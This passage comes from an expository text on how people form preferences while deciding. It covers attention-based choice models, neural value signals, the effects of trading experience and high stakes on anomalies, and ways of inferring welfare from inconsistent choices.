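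The economist Robert Sugden objects that this defence undermines itself. If an employee has no settled view about saving, the employer has no judgement of hers to follow. She may be content with 3% after a year of saving 3%, and would have been just as content with 6%. To say which is better for her, the employer must either assume that she has true preferences underneath her inconsistent choices or rely on its own opinion of what is good for her. Sugden thinks that people have reason to want the opportunity to get whatever they want when they want it, even if their wants change with the circumstances, and that nobody needs to make their preferences consistent for them.

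This is a strong objection to the phrase "as judged by themselves," but it does little to help the employer choose a default. Employees have almost the same opportunities whether they start at 0% or 3%, so valuing opportunity hardly favours either default. The employer could avoid steering employees by making them all choose, but then everyone would have to make the effort, and some would have to invent a figure on the spot.

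A default is easier to justify when people's preferences are more settled. Most employees join when they have to decide, so enrolling them automatically spares them a delay that many would regret. This evidence does not justify a particular contribution rate, such as 3% or 6%. An employer who sets the rate has to justify it by its effect on people's retirement, and should consider the harm to those who would otherwise have saved more or who are now borrowing to keep up.

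## How a preference forms during a decision

An employee who has no settled view on how much to save still ends up with a contribution rate, and a shopper with no favourite jam may still leave with a jar. If they had no preference to start with, they must have formed one while deciding. The experiments described so far suggest several ways this could happen:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Possible mechanism |
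|---|---|---|
| P-bets and $-bets | Choosing or pricing | Pricing draws attention to the prize |
| Decoy beers | The other beers on offer | One beer gains by comparison with a worse one |
| Disease problem, light bulbs | The wording or the default | Different reasons come to mind first |
| Wine and social security numbers | A number seen beforehand | Thoughts that fit the number come to mind more easily |
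| Even bets with a $6 loss | The other losses in the series | The loss seems large or small beside the others |

In each row of the table, the change affects what people attend to or remember. Not every anomaly works this way. People who gave up $10 by judging two gambles separately made a mistake about money, which didn't require them to form a new preference. For the cases in the table, psychologists have built models of how attention and memory produce a choice.

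### A running total

In an accumulation model, a person considers the options bit by bit, keeps a running total of the evidence, and chooses when the total reaches a threshold. Ian Krajbich and colleagues published a well-known example in 2010, the attentional drift diffusion model, to explain how people choose between snacks. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, give its two update rules:

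Looking left: new total = old total + d(L − θR) + noise

Looking right: new total = old total + d(θL − R) + noise

L and R are the person's ratings of the left and right snacks, and d sets the speed. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of whichever snack she isn't looking at. She takes the left snack if the total reaches +1 and the right one if it reaches −1.

Suppose a woman rates the crisps on the left 5 and the chocolate on the right 6, with θ at 0.3 and d at 0.1. Each step moves the total by 0.1 × (5 − 1.8), or 0.32, towards the crisps when she looks at them, and by 0.1 × (6 − 1.5), or 0.45, towards the chocolate when she looks at that. With some invented noise, her decision might go like this:

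| Step | Looking at | Push | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crisps | +0.32 | +0.10 | 0.42 |
| 2 | Crisps | +0.32 | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Chocolate | −0.45 | +0.12 | 0.36 |
| 4 | Crisps | +0.32 | +0.08 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Crisps | +0.32 | −0.02 | 1.06 |

She takes the crisps, although she rated the chocolate higher. If she had looked at the other snack at every step, and the noise had been the same, the total would have ended at −1.25 and she would have taken the chocolate.

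The model also explains where choice noise comes from. If gaze has no effect and the steps are very small, the chance of choosing each option follows the logit rule exactly, with

s = (variance of the noise) / (2 × d × threshold)

A more careful person sets a higher threshold, and so makes fewer errors but takes longer. The woman who 72% of the time chose a sure £30 over a coin-flip for £100 would do so 87% of the time if she doubled her threshold, but she would need more than three times as long to decide. If the sure amount were £49 and her threshold were unchanged, she would decide in roughly half the time she needs for £30, because the evidence favours the sure money more strongly. Closer choices take longer, which is why researchers studying bets and Allais's problems could treat slow choices as close ones.

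### Adding a third option to the model

Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend had proposed a related model, decision field theory, in 1993. In this model, attention moves between the attributes or possible outcomes of the options. Each option has its own total, and the totals compete:

new total = m × old total − k × (rival's old total) + current advantage

An option's current advantage is how much better it looks than the average on whatever the person is thinking about. The number m sets how much of the old total she keeps, and k is larger for rivals that resemble the option. If there are several rivals, she subtracts a term for each.

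The competition can produce the attraction effect. Suppose a shopper is comparing Simonson's $1.90 and $2.80 beers with the $3.10 decoy, which is no better than the $2.80 one. After a while, their totals are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.6. Let m be 0.9, and let k be 0.2 between the two expensive beers, which are similar, and zero otherwise. If her next thought adds nothing to any total, the $1.90 beer's total falls to 0.27. The $2.80 beer's total rises to 0.27 − 0.2 × (−0.6), or 0.39, because the similar decoy's total is negative.

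Competition also produces the compromise effect in this model, while the similarity effect comes from shifts of attention. When the shopper thinks about quality, her preferences for two nearly identical good beers grow together, and the two split the choices. When she thinks about price, only her preference for the cheap beer grows.

Because the competition takes time to build up, the model predicts that decoys should matter more when people deliberate for longer. This fits the experiments in which slower choices showed a larger attraction effect, but it fits less well with Crosetto and Gaudeul's experiments, in which the effect faded over time.

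### Does looking cause choosing?

In Krajbich's study, participants rated 70 snacks and then chose between pairs of them. According to *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, they more often chose the snack they had looked at for longer, even when they had rated the two equally. Other researchers have steered people's gaze and found that this shifts their choices. But people may also look at a snack because they have already chosen it.

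Zylberberg and colleagues tested this by re-analysing several datasets. In Krajbich's model, moving your gaze from one snack to the other changes each push by d(1 − θ)(L + R), which is 0.77 for the crisps and chocolate but would be only 0.21 for snacks rated 1 and 2. The last snack a person looks at should therefore predict her choice better when she likes both snacks, but it did not in any of the four datasets that recorded the last snack looked at. The model also predicts that people who choose the snack they rated lower should have looked at it for especially long, and the data didn't show this either.

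A model in which people decide first, and then look at their choice while pressing the key, predicted both results. People also became even more likely to look at the chosen snack just after pressing the key, when looking could no longer influence the choice. However, this model doesn't explain why people who looked longer at the first snack were more likely to choose it even when they looked at the other one afterward. Attention probably affects choices between snacks, but by less than the raw correlation between gaze and choice suggests.

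### Do the values themselves move?

None of this shows that people construct their preferences. Krajbich's model treats the ratings as fixed numbers, so the running total could describe someone recalling imprecisely how much she already likes crisps.

Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues looked for signs that the values people place on options change as they decide, in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024). Thirty people said what they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks, then each made 210 choices between pairs of them. They chose the snack with the higher stated price only 64% of the time. For 26 of the 30, the person's other choices predicted a given choice better than their stated prices did.

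The researchers then adjusted the values after each choice, raising that of the chosen snack and lowering that of the rejected one by the same amount, which averaged $0.18 in the best-fitting version. These adjusted values predicted people's choices better than the stated prices did. They also predicted how long people took to choose, although the researchers had not used response times to calculate them.

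Some of this improvement could come from correcting bad prices. If a woman understated how much she likes pretzels, her choices will gradually reveal the error even if her liking never changes. But people who saw the same pair twice were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together. A fixed ranking with independent errors would not produce that pattern, though people who remembered their recent answers might. The researchers suggest that a state of mind, such as a craving for salt, can outlast a single decision and change what people look for in the next few snacks.

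### Asking yourself for reasons

Snack choices take a few seconds, while deciding what to charge for a mug leaves more time to think of reasons. In 2007 Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory, which describes how people might do this:

1. A person breaks the decision into questions, such as why she should keep the mug and why she should take the money.
2. She answers them one at a time. The order depends on the wording of the problem or on what she already owns.
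3. Answering one question makes it harder to think of answers to the next.
4. Her price reflects the balance of the reasons she has thought of.

Suppose a woman knows four reasons to want a mug and four to prefer money instead, but can recall only two from whichever set she considers second. As an owner, she considers the mug first and recalls four reasons to keep it and two to sell. As a buyer, she considers the money first and recalls four reasons to keep it and two to buy the mug. She has the same reasons in memory both times, but her price differs because she constructs it from the reasons she recalls while deciding.

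Such a process could also produce loss aversion. The λ that researchers estimate would then summarize how lopsided a person's reasons were, which would help explain why different questions give different values of λ for the same person.

The theory predicts that making people consider the questions in the other order will weaken the effect, as it did with the builder's light bulbs. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers. The frame shifted choices by 0.92 standard deviations normally and by 0.39 when researchers manipulated the order. The frame also changed the order in which people thought of reasons, by 0.34 standard deviations.

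Because the researchers directly changed the order of people's thoughts, the fall from 0.92 to 0.39 is good evidence that order matters, but weaker evidence that it explains most framing effects. A shift of 0.34 in the order of reasons seems too small to produce a shift of 0.92 in choices by itself, although lists of thoughts are a rough measure of what people think. Telling someone to start with reasons for the other option may also sound like a recommendation. Composto and colleagues, who include Johnson, report that the order and content of people's reasons account for only part of the frame's effect.

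### Values without a scale

Decision by sampling, a theory Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown published in 2006, assumes even less about what people store. A person compares an outcome with a few examples from memory or from the situation, and the outcome's value is its rank among them. If it is better than four out of five, its value is 0.8. The person only needs to be able to tell which of two amounts is larger, and doesn't need a stored scale of utility.

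This would explain why the other losses in a series affected whether people accepted a 50-50 bet with a $6 loss. A $6 loss ranks near the middle of a series from $4 to $8, but among the worst in a series where most losses are smaller. The theory is harder to test when the examples come from memory, because an analyst can choose the memories that fit it.

In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to observe which outcomes come to mind when people choose between gambles. In two experiments, about 50 people each considered eight pairs of gambles. For two minutes per pair, they typed possible outcomes as if they were playing the gambles repeatedly, then chose one of the two gambles. They typed rare outcomes too often and common ones not often enough, and they tended to choose the gamble whose typed outcomes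 were better on average.

Imagining rare outcomes too often could lead people to overweight small probabilities, as prospect theory describes. But the bias may have come from asking participants to type the outcomes they imagined. They avoided repeating themselves, even though accurately imagining a gamble with a 99% chance of £1 means typing £1 almost every time. The bias was also absent from participants' first responses, which matter most if ordinary decisions rely on only a few imagined outcomes.

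### Reasons that follow the choice

In all these models, reasons lead to choices, but an emerging choice may also change how good the reasons seem. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, such as a short commute or working in a cubicle, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary offers, one with a higher salary and more holiday, and the other with a private office and a shorter commute. They rated the features again right after choosing and a week later.

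On average, the ratings favoured the job a student chose by 0.41 points beforehand, 0.95 at the time of the decision and 0.10 a week later. Earlier experiments had found that most of this shift happens before people commit to a choice, so it isn't only an attempt to justify the choice afterwards. Simon and colleagues argue that the shift makes a difficult decision easier by widening a small lead until one option is clearly better.

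A second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, showed how quickly the shift can fade. For the new pair, the lead rose from 0.84 to 1.56 and then fell to 1.01 in about ten minutes. For the original pair, the shift faded among students who chose the private office but not among those who chose the higher salary, and the researchers had no clear explanation for this. Students in the first experiment had also come to think that their chosen job's drawbacks mattered less, and a week later this had barely changed.

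The jobs were imaginary, and the questions named the employer only at the time of the decision, which might have affected the ratings. If the results are right, they fit the idea of partial preferences, because most students chose the job they already leaned towards, and deciding made that preference stronger for a while. Someone who asks people about their preferences just after they choose will therefore overestimate how strong those preferences are.

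### Value signals in the brain

Brain recordings might show whether people or animals have values before they choose. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. They inferred the juices' relative value from the choices. For example, if a monkey picks one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three of apple.

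The recordings came from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that some neurons fired according to the value of one of the juices on offer, some according to the value of the juice the monkey chose, and some according to which juice it chose. Their firing did not depend on whether a juice was on the left or the right. In a later experiment, neurons that tracked the value of one juice responded to it in the same way whatever the alternative was.

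*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted monkeys' comparisons of offers without changing the values they assigned to them. People with damage there also violate transitivity more often than other people. So the area seems to help produce choices rather than merely reflect them.

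For humans, most of the evidence comes from brain scans that measure blood flow. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 such studies covering 3,857 participants. Activity rose with value most consistently in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, and in part of the ventral striatum, which lies deeper. This happened both when people made decisions and when they received rewards, whether the reward was money or something else, such as food. Other regions, including the anterior insula, seemed to respond to anything very good or very bad. The method shows where studies agree in finding a signal but doesn't measure how strong the signal is.

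### Dividing by the total

Some neurons don't treat options independently. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found that neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, respond to an option's value relative to the others available. They explained this by divisive normalization, a process that also occurs in vision. In its simplest form, the signal for option i is:

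signal for i = Vᵢ / (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ)

Suppose one snack is worth 10 to someone and another 8, and that she chooses between the signals by the logit rule with s at 0.1. Now add a third snack that she can see but not choose:

| Third snack | Signal for the better snack | Signal for the worse snack | Gap | Chooses the better snack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 75% |
| Worth 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 73% |
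| Worth 7 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 69% |

A more valuable third snack shrinks the gap between the normalized values of the other two and causes more mistakes. But dividing both values by the same total never changes their order, so this form of normalization makes choices noisier without reversing a stable preference. It therefore can't explain why adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose one particular beer.

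In 2013, *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making* reported that, as predicted, a valuable third option made monkeys and people less accurate at choosing between the other two. The next year, Bolton Chau and colleagues found the opposite in difficult choices. People were more accurate when the third option was valuable but couldn't be chosen. Chau and colleagues explained this by inhibition between competing options, which can slow a decision and give people more time to find the better one.

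Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp (2018), in *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, ran four experiments with 147 people and did not find that a valuable third option improved accuracy. They concluded that such an option attracts attention and so makes people less accurate. Chau, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making*, re-analysed one of these experiments along with others. They found that valuable third options helped when the two available options were close in value, but that this benefit shrank or reversed when the choice was easy. They proposed that inhibition and normalization run in parallel in different parts of the brain.

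Later work makes a general distractor effect look less likely. *Distractor effects in decision making are related to the individual's style* found no average effect across five datasets with 144 people, and linked the effect's direction to how each person combines the size of a prize with its probability. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* also found no average effect when people learned the values from experience, though individuals again differed. Normalization still has some support. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* reports that stimulating the parietal cortex disrupted the harmful effect of a valuable third option. But *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* found that normalization described learned values poorly, and notes that there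 is little evidence of it in the brain's main valuation areas. Normalization may affect attention more than how much people want things.

### Stored or computed?

Researchers identify a value signal by its correlation with choices or ratings. A value computed a moment earlier would correlate with them as well as a stored one, so the signal does not show that the preference was stored.

The best evidence for stored values is that the monkeys' neurons encoded a juice's value in the same way whatever the alternative was. However, these monkeys had long training with a few juices, so they are like the shopper who came in for apricot jam. Even they must have computed some values. In other experiments, the neurons' activity reflected the amount of juice combined with its probability, its delay or the effort needed to get it, and a monkey can't have stored a value for every combination. It may have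 stored how much it likes grape juice and computed the rest when it saw the offer.

Human brain scans give similar evidence. In the snack experiment, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated more closely with the shifting values that Zylberberg and colleagues had inferred from people's choices than with the prices people had stated beforehand. The signal therefore seems to reflect what a snack is worth to someone at the moment she chooses, even if she would have valued it differently an hour earlier.

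A more direct test would scan the same people while they choose between a P-bet and a $-bet and while they price them. If the signal for the $-bet were stronger during pricing, the pricing task would have changed the value itself. If it stayed the same, the distortion would have to come later, when people turn the value into a price.

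## Whether experience, high stakes or limited effort explain the anomalies

Most people in these experiments had never priced a $-bet or sold a mug to a stranger, and they had little to lose from a bad answer. People who trade for a living, or who have a month's pay at stake, might choose more consistently. Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to discredit preference reversals and ended up confirming them, developed this possibility into a theory in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis is that everyone has coherent preferences but may not act on them in an unfamiliar task, and that people discover what they want with enough practice and a good enough incentive. If he is right, economists would need psychology only to explain the errors people make while they are learning.

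Kahneman replied, as Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, that nobody studies eyesight this way. People overestimate distances in fog, and this error shows that they use blur to judge distance, presumably on clear days too. Similarly, the process that produces a preference reversal may also produce ordinary, consistent choices.

That is a point about method, and Plott could still be right about the facts. If he is, anomalies should fade with practice. Each person should also end up with the same preferences however they practiced, because those preferences existed before the practice.

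### Card dealers

In an experiment published in 2003, the economist John List tested the effect of trading experience on visitors and dealers at a sports-card show in Florida. He gave each person either a ticket stub from the baseball game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games, or a certificate commemorating another player's 300th win, and then offered to swap it for the other item. Because he had assigned the items at random, about half of the people should have swapped if ownership made no difference. The swap was accepted by 45% of dealers and 47% of ordinary visitors who made at least six trades a month, but by only 7% of visitors who traded less often.

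In *Substitutability, Experience, and the Value Disparity*, List (2002) found that experience greatly reduced the gap between buying and selling prices for the same ticket stubs, whether he used an auction or a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. Over 90% of participants said they planned to keep their stubs, which counts against the explanation that dealers swap freely because they see everything as stock for resale.

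Experience with cards also seemed to carry over to other goods. List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, offered people at the card market the familiar swap between mugs and chocolate bars, and those who traded cards most intensively showed less of an endowment effect. This result is awkward for prospect theory, and also for Plott's account, because it is hard to see how years of trading cards, which might teach someone what a card is worth to her, could also teach her how much she likes chocolate.

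### Is it the experience?

People who don't mind parting with their possessions may trade more, in which case experience would not be the cause of their smaller endowment effect. List had some people take part in four trading sessions a week apart, and the effect shrank but did not disappear. PsyPost describes a later experiment, co-authored by List, that gave novices an incentive to trade on eBay for two months. They too showed a smaller endowment effect afterwards.

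Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, looked at what traders might be learning. They gave 74 students in Martinique three rounds of practice with small goods such as coffee, rice and notepads. Trading with each other was optional in some sessions, but in others the students had to trade, because anyone who still had the kind of good they started with lost it. Each student then received either a rewritable DVD or a packet of paper, and could privately swap it for the other.

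After free trading, an average of 32% swapped. After forced trading, 46% did, close to the 50% expected if ownership had no effect. Both groups had seen the same goods, and neither had practised with DVDs or paper, so the students forced to trade can hardly have learned how much they liked those goods. Engelmann and Hollard think they learned that trading is safe. People who are nervous about trading avoid the trades they would learn this from, which would explain why people learn it so slowly in ordinary markets.

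The sample was small, and the difference between the two kinds of session was only borderline significant. Forced trading may also have suggested to students that the experimenters wanted them to swap. Even so, students who kept their goods in other experiments would still have been responding to something besides how much they liked the goods.

### Making inconsistency expensive

Lichtenstein and Slovic had only described a money pump to people whose preferences reversed, but in 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran one. Someone who preferred the P-bet, but priced it at $3.50 and the $-bet at $5, would lose $1.50 each round. Three rounds were enough to eliminate the reversals.

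The disappearance of reversals doesn't show that people discovered a preference they already had. The woman could stop her losses by choosing the $-bet, or by sufficiently lowering her price for the $-bet or raising her price for the P-bet. If she had a hidden ranking, at most some of these changes would match it, but any of them would save her money.

Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren reported in 2003 that people who lost money through inconsistent choices and prices mostly corrected the inconsistency by lowering their prices for the $-bet. They also became more consistent in a second task where nobody was exploiting them. This fits the earlier finding that reversals come mainly from overpricing, but the high price is also the most obvious thing to blame after losing money.

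Other results from repeated markets fit Plott's hypothesis badly. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden found that people bidding repeatedly for gambles moved their bids towards the last market price, though that price was no evidence of what a gamble was worth to them. Bids for the unpleasant noise had likewise converged on a different arbitrary price in each group. When Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer let people trade bets repeatedly, the usual reversals faded but the opposite kind became common, apparently because people had grown wary of $-bets after seeing them lose. In these cases, trading changed the values people stated, in ways that depended on what they had experienced in the market.

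Experience can also create a stable preference where there was none. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, introduced 84 students to unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and the payment for listening. Some students read about the sounds, some also heard them, and others chose between pairs. Some of those who chose were given pairs in which one sound was plainly the better deal, and others were given pairs in which each sound had some advantage. All the students then chose among new sounds, and preferences stabilized fastest among those whose earlier pairs had involved a trade-off.

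Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct preferences when they are new to something and rely on more stable ones later. An economist who observed only the experienced students might think they had discovered their preferences rather than constructed them.

### Where experience helps and where it doesn't

The endowment effect for ordinary objects shrinks with trading, and preference reversals shrink when someone exploits them. The evidence on Allais's problems is mixed. Sugden reports that in his team's experiments, violations of expected utility theory often persisted when people repeated the task for real money. But in 2006 Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker found that choices moved towards the theory when people saw the outcome of each gamble they chose, and less so when they could only think the problem over. Seeing outcomes may have changed how much attention people paid to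 rare events, as it did for the students in Haifa who sampled the odds. The shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people had come to accept the independence axiom.

Expertise can make an anomaly larger. Michael Haigh and List reported in 2005 that people bet less when they saw the results of their bets one at a time than when they saw them in groups of three. Loss aversion predicts this, because single bets lose more often than groups do. The difference was larger among professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade than among students. Framing effects also occur among experts, as the accountants' answers to the disease problem showed.

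Feedback could be one reason for these differences. A trader who refuses good swaps can see other people making them, and the victim of a money pump watches her savings shrink. But someone who reads that 200 people will be saved never learns what she would have chosen had she read about 400 deaths. Many important decisions also provide little feedback. People choose a pension or a house only a few times in their lives, and find out years later, if at all, whether they chose badly.

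### A month's income for the right answer

Perhaps people would avoid anomalies if they had a better reason to think. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. They offered some students a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income. All the problems had a right answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 shillings, though most people first think of 10. The table shows how often students answered correctly:

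| Problem | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions such as the bat and ball | 38% | +10 points |
| Probability problems, in percentages | 11% | −3 points |
| Probability problems, in numbers of people, with a diagram | 25% | +8 points |
| Checking a rule about coloured cards | 19% | −5 points |
| Checking a rule about the drinking age | 59% | +3 points |

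Only the first change was statistically significant. The large bonus made students try harder, since they spent 39% longer on the problems, but an extra minute was associated with only about one more correct answer in a hundred. The two rule-checking problems have the same logic, but the familiar setting made a difference of 40 points, four times the largest effect of money. Students seem mostly to have lacked the right way of looking at a problem, which a bonus doesn't provide. Sixty-eight forecasters, most of them researchers, had expected much more improvement.

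These are errors of reasoning, so they show that extra effort achieves little, but not what happens to preferences. High stakes can change preferences. In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury published an experiment with ten paired lotteries like the ones later used in Innsbruck. When they made the real prizes 90 times as large, the average number of safer choices rose from 5.2 to 7.2. A person with stable preferences may well be more careful with $300 than with $3, so this increase is not an anomaly.

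Game shows offer even larger prizes. In "Deal or No Deal," a contestant owns a sealed case containing an unknown prize. She opens other cases to rule out prizes, while a "banker" offers her a sure sum to stop. In 2008, Thierry Post and colleagues studied 151 contestants from three countries. In the Dutch version, the average prize at the start was nearly €400,000. One contestant, Frank, had eliminated most of the big prizes when the banker offered him €6,000. He turned it down for an even chance of €10,000 or €10, and won €10.

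Contestants generally took more risks after very bad or very good luck. If Frank was still comparing the offer with the fortune he had hoped for, €6,000 would have felt like a loss, and he may have gambled to escape it. Television producers do not pick contestants at random, and Frank had an audience, either of which could have affected the results. But Post and colleagues found similar behaviour in classroom versions with much smaller prizes, so the effect of earlier luck is not just a product of television or of low stakes.

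Professional golfers are experienced and play for high stakes. Every stroke counts equally towards a golfer's total, but each hole has a standard score, called par. Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer analysed 2.5 million putts and found in 2011 that professionals succeeded about two percentage points less often on putts to beat par than on similar putts to match it. They seem to try harder to avoid doing worse than par than to beat it, even though this costs them prize money.

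### Shortcuts as a good use of time

Some researchers accept that anomalies are real and lasting but deny that they are irrational. According to resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed, people use the method that best balances good results against the effort of thinking. In anchoring, a standard example, a person starts from the anchor, adjusts step by step towards her best estimate, and stops when another step isn't worth the effort.

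Suppose a person starts 40 points from the right answer, each step halves the remaining distance, and each step takes effort worth 1.5 cents to her. If each point of error costs her 0.1 cents, the first step saves her 2 cents, so she takes it. The second would save only 1 cent, so she stops 20 points short. If the cost of error rises 100-fold, to 10 cents a point, she takes eight steps and ends up less than a fifth of a point away.

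The Nairobi experiment raised the stakes by this factor. Students considered an obviously random number, either about 20 or about 80, before estimating quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Raising this anchor by 10 raised their estimates by an average of 4.9 with the small bonus and 5.1 with the large one. Enke and colleagues reject this account of anchoring on the basis of their results.

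Gerd Gigerenzer and others defend shortcuts for a different reason. On their view, called ecological rationality, a simple rule can beat a complicated one because it suits the environment where people use it. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 sophisticated methods of dividing money among investments with splitting it equally. None consistently did better than the equal split, because they depend on estimates that past data can't make precise enough.

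Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a rule of this kind for gambles in 2006:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, choose the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the smaller chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger top prize.

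The rule selects a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 at the first step, because 3,000 is much better than nothing. Between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, the worst outcomes are the same and their chances differ by only 5 points, so it selects the chance of 4,000. It reproduces the common ratio effect without utilities or weights. But it would also select a sure 600 over a 99% chance of 5,000. Brandstätter and his co-authors reserve it for gambles with similar average payoffs, so people need another way to tell when to use it.

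### Noisy numbers

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford offered another explanation in 2021, usually called cognitive imprecision. They propose that people have only a rough sense of how large a sum is, even when they can read the figure perfectly well, and sensibly combine it with their experience of what such sums usually are. This shrinks their estimates towards the typical amount:

estimate = (perceived amount)^β × (typical amount)^(1 − β)

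β = v / (v + n)

Here v is the variance of the amounts a person is used to, and n is the variance of the noise in her perception, both measured on a logarithmic scale. With no noise, β is 1 and she takes each amount at face value. The noisier her perception, the more she relies on what is typical. (The full formula also multiplies every estimate by the same constant, which doesn't affect her choices.)

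Suppose β is 0.75, the typical amount is $10, and a woman who doesn't mind risk is choosing between a sure $10 and a 50% chance of $24. Leaving aside the random part of her perception, she estimates the sure sum correctly but perceives the prize as only 24^0.75 × 10^0.25, or $19.28. Half of that is $9.64, so she takes the sure $10, although the gamble pays $12 on average. The prize would have to be about $25 for her to be indifferent. If the amounts were losses, the same arithmetic would make the gamble look less bad than the sure loss, and she would take the gamble.

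So a person can seem to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, even if they have no attitude to risk. The account also explains why people refuse small, favourable bets. A similar shrinking of probabilities could produce the fourfold pattern and explain why people misvalue Oprea's riskless mirrors.

### Can these accounts fail?

The three accounts make different predictions about stakes, and each has trouble with some of the evidence:

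| Account | Anomalies it explains best | Effect of higher stakes | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource rationality | Anchoring, hasty errors | Fewer anomalies | Anchoring in Nairobi |
| Ecological rationality | Errors in artificial or unfamiliar problems | Little, unless the problem changes too | Golfers and professional traders on familiar ground |
| Cognitive imprecision | Caution about small gambles, the fourfold pattern | None, or less caution if people look more carefully | Greater caution with Holt and Laury's large prizes |

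None of the awkward evidence rules out explanations based on cognitive limits. Khaw, Li and Woodford's basic model predicts the same choices when every amount is multiplied by 100, so it can't explain why people become more cautious with larger prizes. But people may perceive amounts imprecisely and also dislike large risks. Golfers may need par as a target to keep up their concentration. And a defender of resource rationality can argue that the Nairobi students stopped adjusting because they didn't know how to improve their estimates, so further thought would have been wasted even with $130 at stake.

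One objection to these replies is that almost any choice can be explained by assuming, after the fact, a suitable environment, typical amount or level of effort that thinking requires. For example, one could say that students who stick to the anchor must find thinking more effortful than students who don't.

Researchers can answer the objection by fixing these quantities in advance. In 2022, Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin did this for cognitive imprecision by controlling which prizes people saw most often. If perception adapts to what is common, people should distinguish common amounts more finely. As predicted, participants were more sensitive to differences between the prizes they had seen more often when making their choices. They were also faster and more accurate with familiar numbers when asked which of two numbers was larger, a task that involves no risk or preference.

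This is good evidence that noisy perception affects risky choice, but such noise can't explain every anomaly. Imprecision about numbers can't explain why students keep a mug when they could trade it for chocolate, since that trade involves no numbers. It could explain why people choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher only if they perceived numbers less precisely, or had a different idea of a typical amount, when setting prices than when choosing. Measuring those differences independently would make the explanation much more convincing.

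## Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

An adviser, government or computer program meant to give people what they want usually has to infer their preferences from what they choose and say. If their choices contradict each other, it has to determine which ones reflect what they want. Economists met this problem when judging whether a policy makes people better off. Researchers who train AI systems on human judgements now face it too, but they often don't see the contradictions because they ask each question only once.

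### Keeping the choices that agree

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule for judging which options are better for a person without knowing why her choices are inconsistent. The rule ranks option A above option B if she never chooses B when A is available. If her choice between them depends on the wording, the default or an anchor, the rule ranks neither above the other.

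The hypothetical student might either buy or turn down the average wine at any price from $5 to $30. By this rule, buying the bottle for $4 is better for her than going without it, and buying it for $35 is worse. The rule doesn't determine whether buying it for $25 is better or worse for her.

The rule can't produce a cycle, provided we know what she would choose from every set of options. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A, and we offered her all three. She couldn't pick A, because ranking C above A rules out choosing A when C is available. Picking B or C would break one of the other two rankings in the same way. But the rule leaves many options unranked for people who contradict themselves often.

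Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left and step in front of a car coming from the right. This doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, and the choices they make when they notice the traffic are better evidence of what they want. An economist should justify discarding a choice with other evidence, such as a test of what the person knew. Asking the person which of her choices she stands by doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is another choice, which may also depend on the conditions in which she makes it.

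Few cases are as clear as the pedestrian's. Someone who chooses one programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the other when they are described as deaths, may have understood both descriptions. Bernheim and other colleagues later compared three reasonable ways of identifying mistakes and found that they picked out different choices, even for simple gambles.

### The rational agent inside

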